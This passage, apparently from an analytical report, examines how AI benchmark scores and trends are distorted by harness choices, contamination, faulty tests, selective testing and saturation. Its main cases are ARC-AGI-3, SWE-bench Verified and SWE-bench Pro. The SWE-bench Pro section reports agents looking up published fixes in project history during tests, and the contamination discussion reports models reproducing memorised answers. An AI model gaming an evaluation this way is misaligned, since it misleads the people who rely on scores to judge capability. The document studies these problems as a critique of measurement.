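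Luck of this kind affects a trend most when developers first start testing multiple variants privately. Going from one variant to 27 adds 20 points in the example, but going from 27 to 100 adds only about 5 more. A series that covers the years when private testing became common could therefore rise too steeply for a while and then return to nearly the right slope.

Singh and colleagues also found that a few large companies received much of the voting data, and that training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test. Such training is benchmark-targeted optimisation, which can inflate the trend for longer than selection does. LMArena disputed several of the paper's figures, including its estimate of how much exposure open models received.

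### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness on the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how much of each game a model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

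OpenAI had argued for these features two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and compacted long histories, Sol's score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

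The foundation kept the harness simple because it wanted to measure the model's own ability to learn, not the skill of the engineers who built tools around it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is good evidence against harnesses designed for particular games, but weaker evidence against the Provider Adapter harness, which uses general features that developers can apply to any task.

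Either figure could be used in a trend, but only with scores obtained in the same way. Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW later pointed out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. In that harness, the score rose by 55 points from Sol to Astra. The mixed comparison shows a 92-point rise, but 37 of those points come from changing the harness.

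Analysts cannot fix the mixed series by subtracting a constant, because the size of the harness effect varies. The table gives Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
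| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

OpenAI's figures for Sol don't supply the missing earlier score either, because they are for the public tasks, not the semi-private ones used for the leaderboard. ARC Prize describes the public tasks as harder, yet Sol scored higher on them in the official harness, so nobody can reliably convert its public score of 38.3% into a semi-private one.

For now, the Standard series is the better choice for a trend, since it has results for many earlier models on the same tasks and Astra's score leaves room for improvement. However, Astra wrote unusually precise notes in its own compact notation, and such notes raise scores under the Standard harness. Some of the 55-point gain may reflect this better note-taking, which matters less to customers whose software preserves the model's reasoning. ARC Prize would count good note-taking as part of the ability it wants to measure.

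The Standard results are not perfectly comparable with one another either. ARC Prize's testing policy uses single runs with a limit of $10,000 each, but every Astra run cost more than $17,000. Astra also did worse with low reasoning effort than with none, and one run at each level is not enough to tell whether this was chance.

ARC Prize now reports both harnesses on its leaderboard, with labels. A company's launch post may not make the distinction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says simply that the model reached the top of ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. Figures in launch posts can also change after publication. TNW cites a Fortune comparison that found OpenAI had altered five. A FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, harness and run.

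### Re-testing whole lines of progress

Researchers have sometimes re-examined years of published results to check whether a field had advanced as much as reported. Three well-known studies found much less progress than expected, and a fourth found that progress was real even though the scores were too high.

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected results that search engine papers from 1998 to 2008 had reported on shared test collections from TREC, a series of evaluations run by NIST. The papers claimed dozens of improvements, many of them statistically significant. But the study found little evidence that search quality had risen over the period, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic system from the original TREC evaluations.

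Most papers had compared a new method with a weak baseline, often one below the median of the original systems. If ten papers in a row each raise a score from 0.20 to 0.22, each can report a 10% gain. Multiplying the gains together would suggest that search had become 2.6 times better, even though the best score was still 0.22. *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?* (2009), by the same group, supported this finding with results from five public search systems on nine collections, which served as a common reference for comparing the original TREC entries.

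In language modelling, scores really had improved, but researchers had misjudged why. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, studied models that predict the next word of a text. These models are usually scored by perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, the best published perplexity had fallen from 78.4 for a large LSTM in 2014 to 62.4 for a design found by automatic search in 2016. The LSTM is a type of neural network from the 1990s, so newer designs seemed responsible for the gain.

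Melis and colleagues used an automatic procedure to tune the settings of both old and new designs. Their best LSTM reached 58.3, with fewer than half as many parameters as the record-holder from 2016. The tuned LSTM used methods to prevent overfitting that had improved since 2014, so the field had made some useful progress. But a trend line through the published records was a poor guide to how much the new designs had contributed.

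Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found a similar problem in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). Metric learning trains a network to turn images into lists of numbers that are close together for similar images. Recent papers often claimed more than double the accuracy of methods a decade older, but many paired their new method with a stronger network than the old method had used. Some also used accuracy on the test set to decide when to stop training, which inflates scores. When Musgrave and colleagues gave all the methods the same network and tuned them equally on separate data, the newer ones were only marginally better.

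In these two cases, the published gains came partly from new methods and partly from better conditions, such as more tuning or a larger network. Because conditions improved over time, they made the upward trend in scores steeper. Re-testing the methods under the same conditions removes this effect.

The results for images were more encouraging. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) worried that a decade of competition on the same test images had led researchers to overfit to them. They followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, and ran many older and newer models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

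However, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the original ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If two models scored 70% and 80% on the original, the better one would lead by about 11 points on the new test. If researchers had been fitting their models more and more closely to the old images, the newer models should have lost more accuracy than the older ones, but they lost slightly less. The bias was large but did not grow, and the trend in the original scores slightly understated progress.

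*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that errors in judging how recognisable each image was had led the team that built the new test to choose harder images than intended. After this correction, only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The new test gave stronger evidence of progress between models than of their true accuracy.

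### A re-test of reasoning models

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested small open models whose mathematical reasoning other papers claimed to have improved, using the same software, hardware, prompts and settings for each. They also repeated runs with different random seeds. This matters on the popular AIME 2024 test, which has only 30 problems, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points.

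The study found that most of the models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems, improved much less than their papers had claimed. Models from the same period that had learned from worked examples did better, and their gains held up more consistently on other tests.

The comparison of older and newer base models by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues resembles the metric learning study because it gave all the models the same additional training. GSM1k is closer to the ImageNet study because it tested existing models on new questions.

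These studies used models that outsiders could download. Outsiders can test the leading commercial models on new questions or run several of them in one harness, as ARC Prize does, but only while the developers still offer the old versions. They cannot give an old commercial model the training that a new one received, so they cannot repeat the most revealing part of these experiments.

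## SWE-bench: contamination, faulty tests and re-runs in one record

SWE-bench, one of the most widely quoted tests of AI programming, has had leaked answers, faulty tests and changes of harness. The record covers three versions: the original benchmark from 2023, a smaller set called SWE-bench Verified from August 2024, and a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, from September 2025.

### How an item is built and graded

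Each SWE-bench item comes from a real change to an open-source project. Someone reported an issue, such as a bug or a missing feature, on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. A contributor wrote a fix, and the project's maintainers merged it together with new tests. SWE-bench gives a model the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. The model has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code.

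Software then runs two groups of tests on the patched code. The first group fails on the old code and passes with the original fix. The second group passes before and after the fix, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else. The model isn't shown any of these tests, and its patch is credited only if it passes all of them.

Contributors wrote the tests to check their own fixes, so a different solution can fail even if it works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, in which a user reported that the library ignored one of its settings. The tests require a warning message whose exact wording the contributors had settled in a discussion not shown to the model.

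### From the original to SWE-bench Verified

The original benchmark has 2,294 items from 12 Python projects, according to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026). In early August 2024, the best agent solved 20% of them. OpenAI suspected that many of the unsolved items were unfair and recruited 93 developers to review 1,699 items. Three developers rated each item, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the reviewed items, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

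Using the Agentless harness, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified. An analyst who joined the two versions into one series would therefore see the score double with no change in the model. Verified has a larger share of easy items, but OpenAI found that scores also rose within each difficulty level, as would be expected if the review had removed impossible items.

The two scores also suggest that many discarded items were usable. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the items that passed the review, those items account for about 10.5 of its 16 points on the original benchmark. The other 5.5 points would then have come from discarded items, which means it solved about 8% of them. OpenAI acknowledged that the review had probably removed too many items.

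### Two audits of Verified

SWE-bench Verified still contained faulty items, and two later audits disagreed about how many. The audits were *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, by Brand and Denain (2025) for Epoch AI, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

| | Epoch AI, June 2025 | OpenAI, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Items of interest | 85 that none of five leading systems solved | 138 that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts |
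| Items inspected | 40 | 138 |
| Reviewers | The report's authors | At least six software engineers for each item |
| Faulty items found | 14 (35%) | 82 (59.4%) |
| Share of all 500 items | 5–10% (extrapolated) | 16.4% (other items not inspected) |

The results differed because OpenAI's reviewers were more likely to call an item faulty. They had more chances to notice a problem, since a flag from any one engineer sent the item to a second team for checking. OpenAI also looked at more items, but that doesn't explain the difference. If 35% of its 138 items had been faulty, as in Epoch AI's sample, the total would have been 48, or just under 10% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain had also tried to be strict, and thought a looser standard would put the error rate near 5%.

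Of the 82 items OpenAI found faulty, about 49 had tests that required a particular implementation. One test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a working patch that uses another name fails. About 26 other items had tests for behaviour that the description left out. In one item from the mathematics library SymPy, the original fix dealt with three issues, but the description given to the model covers only one.

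### Wrong patches that pass

Both audits started from items that models often failed, so they were unlikely to find wrong patches that the tests had accepted. If a model passes 400 of the 500 items, but 40 of those patches are wrong and 40 of its 100 rejected patches are right, the errors cancel and its score of 80% is correct. An auditor who examined only the failures would raise it to 88%.

The best evidence on whether maintainers would accept AI patches comes from METR, which asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 items from SWE-bench Verified without knowing who or what had written each one. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged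 them all, so METR divided all acceptance rates by 68%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the models' average test score, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

Maintainers rejected some of the patches because they did not solve the issue or broke other code, errors that the tests should have caught. They rejected others for poor style, which SWE-bench was never meant to grade, so the rejections do not show that half of the patches are wrong. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review.

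The gap also seemed to grow over time. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had set records, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn items the difference reversed. The study is strong evidence that test scores overstate how much usable code models write, but only weak evidence that they overstate how fast models improve.

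METR also had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 items, and they found a valid patch for only one item. The five models had failed about 44% of the 95 items. If 16.4% of items were faulty and impossible to pass, they would account for over a third of the failures, or about ten of the 27 items. The models may have got some of those items wrong anyway, but one item is still fewer than OpenAI's audit suggests. However, METR had not picked the patches at random, and maintainers who reject a third of human fixes may also reject working patches.

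### Scores above the implied ceiling

If 82 of the 500 items are impossible to solve without hidden information, a model that lacks this information can score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The record was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit, so there seemed to be at most 2.7 percentage points left to gain.

Later scores were well above that level. R&D World (2026) compiled figures from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, Claude Mythos Preview 93.9% and Claude Mythos 5 95.5%. Even if both Mythos models solved all 418 sound items, Mythos Preview must also have passed about 52 of the 82 faulty ones, and Mythos 5 about 60.

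Dividing old FrontierMath scores by the share of sound items gave plausible estimates of the corrected scores. Doing the same here would give Mythos Preview 112%, an impossible score.

Uncertainty about the ceiling has a large effect on forecasts. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had a method for converting SWE-bench scores into time horizons, but had never published it because the benchmark seemed to level off at an unknown point below 100%. By this method, the 50% horizon rose from 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, to 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%. The models came out 61 days apart, which would imply a doubling every 24 days. Another commenter noted that METR's most recent estimate of the doubling time was 4.3 months.

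The high scores have four possible explanations: the models reproduced fixes from their training data, they guessed what the tests required, someone had repaired the items, or OpenAI's audit had overstated the faults.

SWE-bench Verified's issues and fixes are public, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test whether they could recall details of the items. All three reproduced original fixes or exact wording from issues for at least some items. GPT-5 had seen the answers and might have given them away in its questions, so OpenAI used a second model to check for this in the strongest cases.

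This shows that the models had been trained on some of the benchmark, but OpenAI does not report how many items they had memorized or how many points this added to their scores. GPT-5.2 gave stronger evidence by solving 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these, from the web framework Django, required a parameter that was not in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced it.

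A model with this kind of memory can pass a faulty item that it would otherwise fail. The effects of contamination and faulty tests can therefore partly cancel out, and a contaminated model may score close to what it would have scored on a clean, corrected test.

Anthropic checked its own results for memorised answers. According to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used a Claude model to estimate the probability that each patch came from memory, along with a simpler check for copied text. *Section 6*, from the same set of summaries, reports that Mythos Preview's gains remained however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspicious patches. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it is less convincing for items where a model needs to remember only one function name, because the rest of the patch could be original.

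OpenAI accepts that a model might guess a name like `get_annotation` on its own. A stronger model may be better at following a project's naming conventions, or may fix related bugs that the issue did not mention. Recalling a later version of Django falls between guessing and contamination, since an experienced Django programmer might know it too.

Some developers have changed the set of items they test on. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 items and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. For later releases, Anthropic repaired the problem items and used all 500. The problems Epoch AI describes are technical, such as tests that need network access, and it leaves out 16 items for such reasons. That is far fewer than the 52 to 60 faulty items that the strongest models must have passed. Repairs like these also would not make an overly strict test more lenient.

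OpenAI's audit may have overstated how many items are impossible to solve. OpenAI described the faulty items as extremely difficult or impossible, and the audited pool included some that o3 had sometimes solved. Epoch AI's lower estimate, that 5–10% of items are faulty, would still put the ceiling at 90–95%, slightly below Mythos 5's score. Overcounting can therefore explain much of the gap between that score and the ceiling implied by the audit, but probably not all of it.

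A mixture of guessing, memory and overstated faults seems most likely. Researchers could separate them by using fixes made after a model was trained to write new items with equally strict tests. If the model passed those too, it would be guessing well.

The SWE-rebench benchmark already uses fresh issues, though it wasn't designed for this comparison. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that leading models were nearly 6 points apart on issues from early 2026, while the top six on Verified were within 1.3 points. It attributes the difference to contamination, but scores on Verified would also bunch together if the models had all solved every item they could.

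### The same model in different harnesses

On 12 February 2026, eleven days before OpenAI published its audit, Epoch AI changed its harness for SWE-bench Verified. It upgraded the tools and the environment for running code, raised the limits on how much text a model could process, and re-ran key models. In its changelog, Epoch AI reported that performance improved "significantly" but did not give old and new scores side by side.

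The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but other comparisons show how much a harness can matter. The first three rows of the table come from Brand and Denain. The last comes from gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which does not make clear whether Epoch AI's figure predates the upgrade.

| Model | Lower score on Verified | Higher score on Verified | Difference (points) |
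|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-Agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | 10.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% (standard harness) | 70.2% (custom harness) | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (DeepSeek, with Agentless) | 24.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% (Epoch AI) | 76.3% (OpenAI) | 8.3 |

Each of these differences is larger than the six points the record gained in the six months before OpenAI's audit. Epoch AI reduced the problem by showing only results from the new harness in its default chart. An analyst who kept the old results alongside the new ones would see a jump in February 2026 that new models did not cause.

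The SWE-bench team also keeps its own leaderboard, on which it runs all models with the same simple agent. Willison welcomed the leaderboard's February 2026 update because the scores did not come from the models' developers. The team labels small changes to the agent with version numbers and avoids tuning it for higher scores. This makes the results more useful for tracking a trend, though the models might score higher with better tools.

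### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had built to be harder and less exposed to contamination. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 items from 41 projects, with fixes that average 107 lines of code across four files. Fixes in Verified are usually much shorter, and engineers could make about 90% of them in under an hour.

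SWE-bench Pro has three parts. The 731 public items come from projects whose licences may discourage companies from training on the code. Another 276 come from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale AI is holding back the remaining 858 for later checks. Human experts also added a list of requirements to each item so that models would not be tested on unstated ones.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that scores on the public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% is GPT-5's score in Scale AI's harness. The 80.3% is Anthropic's own figure, which The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* attributes to Fable 5 and R&D World attributes to Mythos 5.

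Much of the early part of this rise came from looser limits. Scale AI's first runs capped the cost and allowed each model only 50 turns. Scale AI acknowledged that this held scores down and started new runs with no cost cap and 250 turns. GPT-5's score then went from 23.3% to 41.8%, so 18.5 of the 57 points came without a new model. The newer run also specifies high reasoning effort, which may have contributed to the gain.

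Models can score higher in their developers' own harnesses. In *SWE-bench Pro*, Morph, which sells coding tools, lists GPT-5.2 Codex at 56.4% in OpenAI's harness and 41.0% in Scale AI's. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety re-ran models and reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's agent, but the scores were lower with a plainer harness.

Some agents also looked up the published fix during the test. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes an experiment in which Cursor hid the project's later history and restricted internet access. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

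Cursor found that 63% of the model's successes used a fix it had looked up. Those successes accounted for about 55 points, but blocking access lowered the score by only 14, so the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those items anyway. An estimate of inflation based only on how often the model looked up answers would be far too high.

### The audit of Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of Pro's public items and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 items as possibly faulty. AI agents then examined the code and tests for the flagged items, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 items to be broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged item, and 249 were identified as broken (34.1%).

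Unlike the audit of Verified, this one also counted tests lenient enough to let incomplete fixes pass. The agents judged lenient tests to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. Without these items, their estimates of the faulty share are much closer, at 23.3% and 24.7%. The two groups therefore largely agreed on how many items were unfair to correct solutions, and disagreed mainly about how many were too easy to pass.

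If models could never pass the unfair items, the highest possible score would be 75–77%. Anthropic's 80.3% was already above that, so some of these items must be passable. An independent audit of the whole set, reported in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15–24% of the items as unsolvable, but some of those may be passable too.

Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, checked the grading of individual patches. According to Morph, it found that Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of incorrect patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. If a is the proportion of items a model really solves, these rates give

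observed score = 0.76a + 0.085(1 − a) = 0.085 + 0.675a

At these rates, a model that solves 26% of the items would get the right score. Weaker models would score too high and stronger ones too low, and measured gains would be about a third smaller than true gains. A perfect system would score only 76%, so these rates cannot apply to the strongest recent models if their scores are correct.

OpenAI had a competitive interest in both audits, because Anthropic held the record on each benchmark when OpenAI withdrew its support. GPT-5.5 was more than 20 points behind on Pro. Independent checks are therefore useful, and those by Epoch AI, Datacurve and the LessWrong author also found substantial numbers of faults.

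The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in June 2026, because some models had copied fixes from project histories. The index kept its name after the change, but GPT-5.5's score, using OpenAI's Codex agent, rose from 65 to 76, moving it ahead of Opus 4.8.

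Scale AI released a second version of SWE-bench Pro, with 642 validated public items, on 22 September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 came out the same day, and Morph lists it at 89.9%, nearly 10 points above Fable 5. If Anthropic used the original 731 items, the model must have passed many of the unfair ones. If it used the new version, part of the increase may come from the corrections.

### Which claims about progress hold up

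The early rise on Verified is well supported. In METR's sample, where all results come from Epoch AI's older harness, the pass rate rose from about 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to about 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), or roughly 28 points a year. METR estimated that the rate at which maintainers would accept the solutions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, which would still be an improvement of about 18 points a year. Both models could have seen the public fixes in training, so exposure alone does not explain the difference, though the newer model may have retained more of them.

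The slowdown in late 2025 is harder to interpret. Scores rose from GPT-4o's 33.2% in August 2024 to 74.9% a year later, then to only 80.9% over the next six months. On the logit scale, the pace fell from 0.15 to 0.06 a month. If 83.6% had been the highest possible score, rescaling to that limit would remove the slowdown, giving 0.21 a month in both periods.

But the later scores show that 83.6% was not a firm limit, and models still had sound items left to solve. GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%, so it failed 100 items. If the 31 nearly impossible items it solved were all among the 82 faulty ones, it failed 51 faulty items and 49 sound ones.

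The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, because GPT-5, which set the 74.9% record, was tested on only 477 of the 500 items. Its score on all 500 could have been from 71.5%, if it had failed the other 23, to 76.1%, if it had solved them all. The gain to 80.9% was therefore between about 5 and 9 points.

Scale AI's runs on Pro provide some independent support for a slow period. With the 250-turn limit, Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) scored 42.7%, GPT-5 (August) 41.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 (November) 45.9%, each with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 reached 51.9% and GPT-5.4 reached 59.1%, but Scale AI had switched harnesses by then. Coding scores seem to have improved slowly in the second half of 2025, but the data do not show a lasting slowdown.

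Progress on Pro was real but much slower than in the headline figures. Scores rose 38.5 points, from GPT-5's 41.8% under the looser limits to 80.3%, in the ten months between the two models' releases. That is just under 4 points a month, compared with 7 in OpenAI's summary. In Scale AI's own runs, the best score rose less than 2 points a month, to 61.5% by July 2026, but Scale AI had not tested Anthropic's strongest models.

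Leaked public items do not seem to explain most of the improvement. In Scale AI's runs, the best score rose by 38 points on the public items (from 23.3% to 61.5%) and by 34 points on the private startup code (from 17.8% to 51.5%). The 4-point difference between these increases is well within the combined margin of error of about 8 points. Looser limits and the new harness contributed to both increases. This comparison does not cover developers' own runs, including the 80.3%. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, puts the model's score on Pro about three months ahead of the trend but warns that memorisation may have contributed.

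## Measurement ceilings and the joining of successive benchmarks

Leading models eventually score close together near the top of almost every benchmark, as they did on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years of a benchmark's release. A trend that covers a longer period therefore has to combine results from several benchmarks.

### Three ceilings and a floor

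The most familiar ceiling is the maximum score, 100%. Gains in percentage points shrink as scores approach it, even if ability keeps rising at the same pace.

Faulty items lower a benchmark's ceiling. For example, if models never got credit on the faulty problems in the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4, no model could score above 62%. When Krakauer fitted S-shaped curves to MMLU scores, the best-fitting curve levelled off at 94%. This is close to the 93.5% ceiling implied by the estimate that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, but the match may be a coincidence because the curve is based on only seven points.

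The third ceiling is the difficulty of the hardest item, which limits measurement even on a scale with no maximum. METR's time horizon can keep growing, but METR cannot measure it reliably once models complete nearly all of its longest tasks.

Benchmarks also have a floor, where weak models all score close to zero. If a model starts at 0.7% and its odds of success rise by a constant factor of 2.7 a year, which is one unit on the logit scale, its next four yearly scores would be 1.8%, 4.7%, 12% and 27%. A chart of these percentages would seem to show a breakthrough, although progress on the logit scale is steady.

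In the table, the same steady progress continues from 50% upwards. The table also shows what the scores would be if 10% of the items were faulty and never earned credit.

| Year | True ability (logits) | Score on a sound test (%) | Standard error with 41 items (logits) | Score with 10% faulty items (%) | Logit of that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.31 | 45 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 73 | 0.35 | 66 | 0.65 |
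| 2 | 2 | 88 | 0.48 | 79 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 3 | 95 | 0.73 | 86 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 4 | 98 | 1.18 | 88 | 2.03 |

On the sound test, the yearly gain falls from 23 percentage points to 3, and converting the scores to logits restores the steady gain of one unit a year. On the test with faulty items, the yearly gain in logits still falls, from 0.85 to 0.24, because the logit formula assumes a ceiling of 100% and the real ceiling is 90%. An analyst who knew the real ceiling could correct for it by dividing the scores by 0.9 before converting them.

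The logit scale also magnifies noise near the ceiling. For a test of n items and a success rate p,

standard error in logits ≈ 1 / √(n·p(1 − p))

On a 41-item test, the standard error is about 0.3 logits for a model that solves about half the items and about 1 logit for one that solves 40 (97.6%). In the example, 1 logit is a year's progress.

A perfect score has no finite logit, so analysts have to replace it with a slightly lower score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 99.9%, which is 6.9 logits. On a 41-item test, solving the last item would then raise a model from 3.7 logits to 6.9, almost as large a gain as going from 50% to 40 correct answers.

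The noise grows because an item that nearly every model solves or fails provides little information about which model is better. In Esposito and Zhang's theoretical model, an item distinguishes best between leading models when its difficulty matches their ability, and it becomes less useful as their ability exceeds its difficulty or they train on it.

The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in test design. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test measures ability precisely, but only over a narrow range. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wider range but has fewer questions at each level, so its results are noisier. Adding questions improves precision across the whole range.

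### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, drawn mainly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest that seems achievable, and stagnated when its top models are indistinguishable but could still score much higher.

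They measure saturation with an index based on the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of items n:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index R compares the gap between the two scores with the expected noise. It is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise and close to 0 when the gap is large. R was at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

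This count depends heavily on the formula for noise. The usual formula divides by n, the number of test items, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test with 10,000 items. By the usual formula, the gap is almost five standard errors, so the test clearly separates the models. With √n, the saturation index is 0.78 and the test counts as highly saturated. When the researchers used n instead, the benchmarks' ranking changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

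The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't measure how close scores are to the benchmark's actual ceiling. If five models all scored about 30%, the benchmark could look saturated when progress on it had only stalled.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The index was high for 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant by itself, but age remained a predictor in a model that included the other factors. The effect of test size is partly built into the formula, since a larger test lowers the index even when the scores are the same. Larger tests still have an advantage, because they can detect smaller differences between models.

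Among the 60 benchmarks in the study, private tests were about as saturated as public ones. Keeping a test private prevents leaks, but models can still improve at the task, and developers can train on similar problems. Only four of the benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed any benefit of privacy that was not very large. Its result is still a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone.

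The researchers also found documented problems, such as contamination or wrong answers, in 40 of the benchmarks. These benchmarks were more saturated than the others, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9. The problems may have made the tests easier to saturate, or researchers may have had more time to find problems in the older tests.

### More precise estimates for stronger models

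Zhu combined 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks into one scale, which measured the most capable models more precisely than the least capable. The median standard error was 0.084 for the most capable fifth of models and 0.187 for the least capable fifth. Zhu had expected the opposite, because saturation should make the strongest models the hardest to measure.

The main reason is that developers and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks. Zhu could explain 13% of the variation in standard errors without including the number of scores per model, and 69% after including it. This is compatible with the saturation study because a single benchmark loses precision as models approach its ceiling, but a combined scale can stay precise if researchers keep adding harder tests.

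Precise estimates can still be biased, because the standard errors don't account for inflation from contamination. Zhu linked older and newer tests through ten anchor benchmarks, which had scores from many models before and after July 2024. Six of the nine anchors that could be checked worked differently for models from different years, as they would if newer models had seen the questions.

Removing those six anchors hardly changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it changed the distances between them. This affected Zhu's main result, the yearly fall in AI prices at constant quality. With capability estimates not adjusted for error, the fall shrank from about 59% a year to about 32% (from 0.89 to 0.38 in logarithms).

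The result is less worrying for trends in capability, because the average capability of the models on sale rose by similar amounts with all ten anchors (1.48 standard deviations) and without the six (1.55). But a stable ranking does not guarantee the accurate distances an analyst needs to tell whether one gain was larger than another.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The best-known combined scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It applies the S-shaped formula from Ho and colleagues and gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope.

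Models that have taken more than one benchmark make it possible to join them. Suppose two benchmarks have the same slope, set at 1 so that capability is in logits:

- An old model scores 50% on the old benchmark.
- A middle model scores 90% on the old benchmark and 20% on the new one.
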